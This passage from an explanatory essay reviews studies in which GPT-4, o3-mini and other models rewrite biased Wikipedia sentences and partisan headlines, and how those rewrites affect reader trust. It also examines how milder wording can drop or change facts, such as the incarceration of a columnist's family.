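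A hedge like that is harmless in a sentence about software but could do real damage in one about discrimination. If a model added "although perspectives on the matter vary" to "The court found that the landlord had turned away Black tenants", it would invent no fact but would make the court's finding look like one opinion among several.

Some replacements were no more neutral than the original. An editor cut "noted" from a description of the photographer Mathew Brady, but GPT-4, after writing a critique, described him as "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is longer and just as favourable.

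Other changes altered the facts slightly. One sentence read that, "unfortunately", people in Java rarely use a certain language, mainly because they think it out of date. The editor took out "unfortunately". In the critique version, people use the language "less commonly", "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences". This replaces a claim about how little people use the language now with a claim about a decline, which could be true of a language that millions still speak. The new reason is also too vague to explain the change. The direct version kept "rarely" and the original reason, but added "possibly" to the reason.

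The editors' corrections are also an imperfect standard, because each is one person's judgement and the model sometimes fixed a problem that the editor missed. In one article, the editor changed a statement that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions to say that it "treats" them, which makes the medical claim stronger. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in another. Ashkinaze and colleagues consider these more faithful to the policy, though "claims" arguably breaks the prompt's rule against hinting at how believable a statement is.

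### Words that only sound biased

In a separate test, Ashkinaze and colleagues gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and a Mistral model equal numbers of biased and corrected sentences and asked which were biased. The models were right 58% of the time overall and only 64% with the best prompt, compared with 50% for guessing.

Like the models that misclassified replies to hate speech as hate speech, these models tended to react to judgemental words regardless of who had used them. GPT-4 classified one sentence as biased because it "calls Obama a 'hypocrite'", but the sentence only reported that an advertisement had called him one.

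ChatGPT also suggested removing the accurate descriptor "Zionist" from a sentence that called Lehi, an armed group in British-ruled Palestine, a "zionist paramilitary organization". Zionism was the group's cause, so readers of the shorter version would no longer learn what Lehi was fighting for. A model that removes a word because it is controversial could also delete "white supremacist" from an accurate description of a violent group.

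The models could usually point to a word that sounded subjective, which may explain why GPT-4 did better at correction than at detection. In the correction task, an editor had already established that the sentence was biased, so a model that looked for loaded words would often find the right one. When a user pastes in an unchecked paragraph, no one has established that it is biased.

### Why readers preferred the model's versions

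Ashkinaze and colleagues then showed 147 Americans ten sentences each, with two corrections of every sentence, one by the Wikipedia editor and one by GPT-4. The participants were not told which was which. GPT-4's prompts had all included the reminder to change little. The participants chose GPT-4's version as more neutral in 70% of cases and as more fluent in 61%.

Forcing people to choose can exaggerate a small preference, so the team repeated the neutrality question with 20 people who could also answer that there was no real difference. They gave that answer 21% of the time, but still chose the model's version far more often than the editor's.

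Grammar is probably part of the explanation. The original sentence about Java was missing a word ("they think out of date"). GPT-4 fixed the error, but the editor didn't. Someone comparing the two versions may find the smoother one more professional, and therefore more neutral, even if the bias is the same. Ashkinaze and colleagues also point to the training of chat models, which rewards text that people in general like.

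Another part of the explanation may be that GPT-4 removed more. Readers looking for loaded words will be pleased to see more of them removed, and when asked about neutrality, they don't have to mark a rewrite down for losing a fact.

The participants saw the original with the changes marked, so they could have noticed missing information. The team asked them separately whether information had been removed, and told them to disregard changes that made the text more neutral. They answered that GPT-4 had removed information in 41% or 42% of cases, depending on the method, and that the editors had done so in 40%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the team's own count of three removals in 48 rewrites. Many participants probably counted deleted opinions as lost information despite the instruction, in which case their answers are weak evidence of lost facts.

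Outside an experiment, readers usually have only the finished text, and they can't tell from the calm sentence about railway employees that anything is missing. They can prefer it to the hostile original for good reasons and still know less about what happened. People whose job is to compare texts are harder to please, and the news editors who checked rewritten sentences gave few of the chat models' versions the top grade for either facts or style.

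### Milder words in ten headlines

Milder wording may not win over readers who distrust the source. Feroz and Kunst tested this with opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. They had 121 conservatives rate 20 headlines and kept the ten that these readers trusted least. They then told OpenAI's o3-mini to "replace emotionally charged words with more moderate synonyms" in each headline and the line beneath it, while keeping the facts and the viewpoint.

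Feroz and Kunst recruited 179 Republicans in April 2025 and analysed the answers of 176. Each person read all ten headlines, each randomly shown in its original or milder form. The milder wording raised trust by only 0.05 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.17), so a sizeable benefit is unlikely. Readers also saw about as much bias against conservatives in the milder headlines as in the originals, and were no more willing to consider the argument.

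The simulated readers responded much more strongly. When o3-mini simulated these Republicans, their trust rose by 0.27 points and their ratings of bias fell by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 6. The five other models also predicted improvements on every question. GPT-4o Mini likewise judged its own rewrites of crime news favourably.

Americans judging Wikipedia sentences strongly preferred a model's wording, while Republicans judging headlines were indifferent to it. The first group saw the versions side by side and had to choose between them, whereas the second saw only one version of each headline, as a newspaper's readers would. A change from "attack" to "criticism" is much less noticeable without the original next to it. The political content probably mattered too, because a reader who objects to an argument has little reason to trust it more when its wording gets milder.

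### Reframing the issue

For their second experiment, Feroz and Kunst gave o3-mini more freedom with the same ten headlines. The model had to rewrite them in a way that "lowers emotional intensity and aligns with a conservative communication style". It could rephrase whole sentences, and the examples in the prompt attributed criticisms to unnamed critics. One headline shows the difference:

| Version | Headline |
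|---|---|
| Original | Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate |
| Milder words | Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate |
| Reframed | Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination |

This time the analysis included 348 people, 176 conservative and 172 liberal. Conservatives trusted the reframed headlines more than the originals, by 0.37 points out of seven, and saw less bias against their side, by 0.34 points on the scale from 0 to 6. Across both groups, readers were slightly more willing to consider the argument (0.19 points) and slightly more likely to think the headline told the whole story (0.10).

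The real liberals didn't resent a toned-down version of their own side's argument, although three of the six models predicted that they would. Their trust rose by 0.16 points, and their view of the headlines' bias hardly changed.

These effects are modest. For comparison, readers one standard deviation more familiar with a topic than average trusted a headline about it 0.89 points more, whichever version they saw. Conservatives also particularly distrusted the ten headlines, which left more room for improvement than usual.

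The prompt asked for neutral language but also for a style that suits one political side, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that style from the effect of a calmer tone. An equivalent prompt for a report on racial discrimination in housing might ask the model to make the report acceptable to landlords. They might well trust the new version more, but that wouldn't make it less biased.

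### Whether the reframed headlines make the same claim

The headline about civil rights probably refers to an order that Trump signed on 23 April 2025, three days before Feroz and Kunst collected the headlines. According to a White House fact sheet (2025), the order ended the use of disparate-impact liability in various contexts. Under this legal theory, unequal outcomes between races or other groups can point to unlawful discrimination even if nobody intended it.

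If the headline is about that order, "attack" is a loaded word for something Trump did. "Criticism" and "stance" are calmer, but they describe an opinion, and a reader could conclude that he had only expressed one. The reframed version also turns the columnist's argument that the policy permits discrimination into the view of an unnamed person.

Reframing another headline removed the fact that the government had locked up the writer's family. The original read "Trump is reviving the cruelty that incarcerated my family during World War II", presumably a reference to the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. The version with milder words changed "cruelty" to "harsh treatment". The reframed version said Trump's actions "echo the policies that affected my family", which could also describe rationing. Its readers would not learn about the incarceration unless the line beneath the headline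 mentioned it.

The rewrites also made some claims less certain. A promise that a politician "literally cannot keep" became one he "may be unable to fulfill". JD Vance's "smugness" became "confidence", which many people would take as a compliment.

Feroz and Kunst checked for such changes by showing the pairs of headlines to 88 other conservatives, who reported an added, missing or altered factual claim in 38.1% of their judgements, compared with 24% for the milder versions in the first experiment. The method that raised trust therefore also seemed to change the facts more often. However, the raters were members of the public rather than fact-checkers, and the figures cover additions as well as losses.

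Feroz and Kunst argue that changes in meaning were not the main reason for the higher trust. They repeated their analysis controlling for how similar in meaning each pair of headlines was rated, and the effect stayed the same. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both versions of a headline have the same rating and each person saw one at random, so including the rating could hardly change the estimated difference between them. A better test would be whether the headlines that changed most in meaning also gained the most trust, although ten headlines are too few to give a clear answer.

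The study also did not test whether the headlines were true. Feroz and Kunst warn that the same method could make readers more receptive to misinformation, and recommend checking the facts before reframing anything.

### Instructions to remove emotional language

An instruction to replace emotional words with milder ones preserves the facts only when the words differ just in strength. That is roughly true of "cruelty" and "harsh treatment", but "attack" and "criticism" can be different acts, and so can "drove out" and "relocated". When a word is upsetting because of the event it describes, a milder word describes a different event.

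A stereotype has to be deleted, because a politer synonym would repeat the accusation. In the headline about the war, deleting the emotional word "cruelty" would leave a gap, but the neutral noun "policies" can replace it: "Trump is reviving the policies that incarcerated my family during World War II". This version keeps the fact that the family was imprisoned. The comparison with Trump is still the columnist's opinion, as readers of an opinion page would expect.

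A prompt could tell the model to delete the writer's insults and praise, keep verbs that describe what someone did, and either name whoever holds an opinion or leave the opinion with the writer. Neither study tested such a prompt. GPT-4's results suggest that it would still make some unnecessary changes, and Republicans' indifference to milder words suggests that a careful rewrite may not gain the trust of hostile readers.

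A user therefore has to decide what the rewrite is for. Reframing an argument may help get opponents to read it, provided the writer agrees to the new claim. But if the aim is to remove prejudice from a factual paragraph, higher trust doesn't show that the rewrite worked. Readers may trust "policies that affected my family" more because it is a milder accusation against the government.
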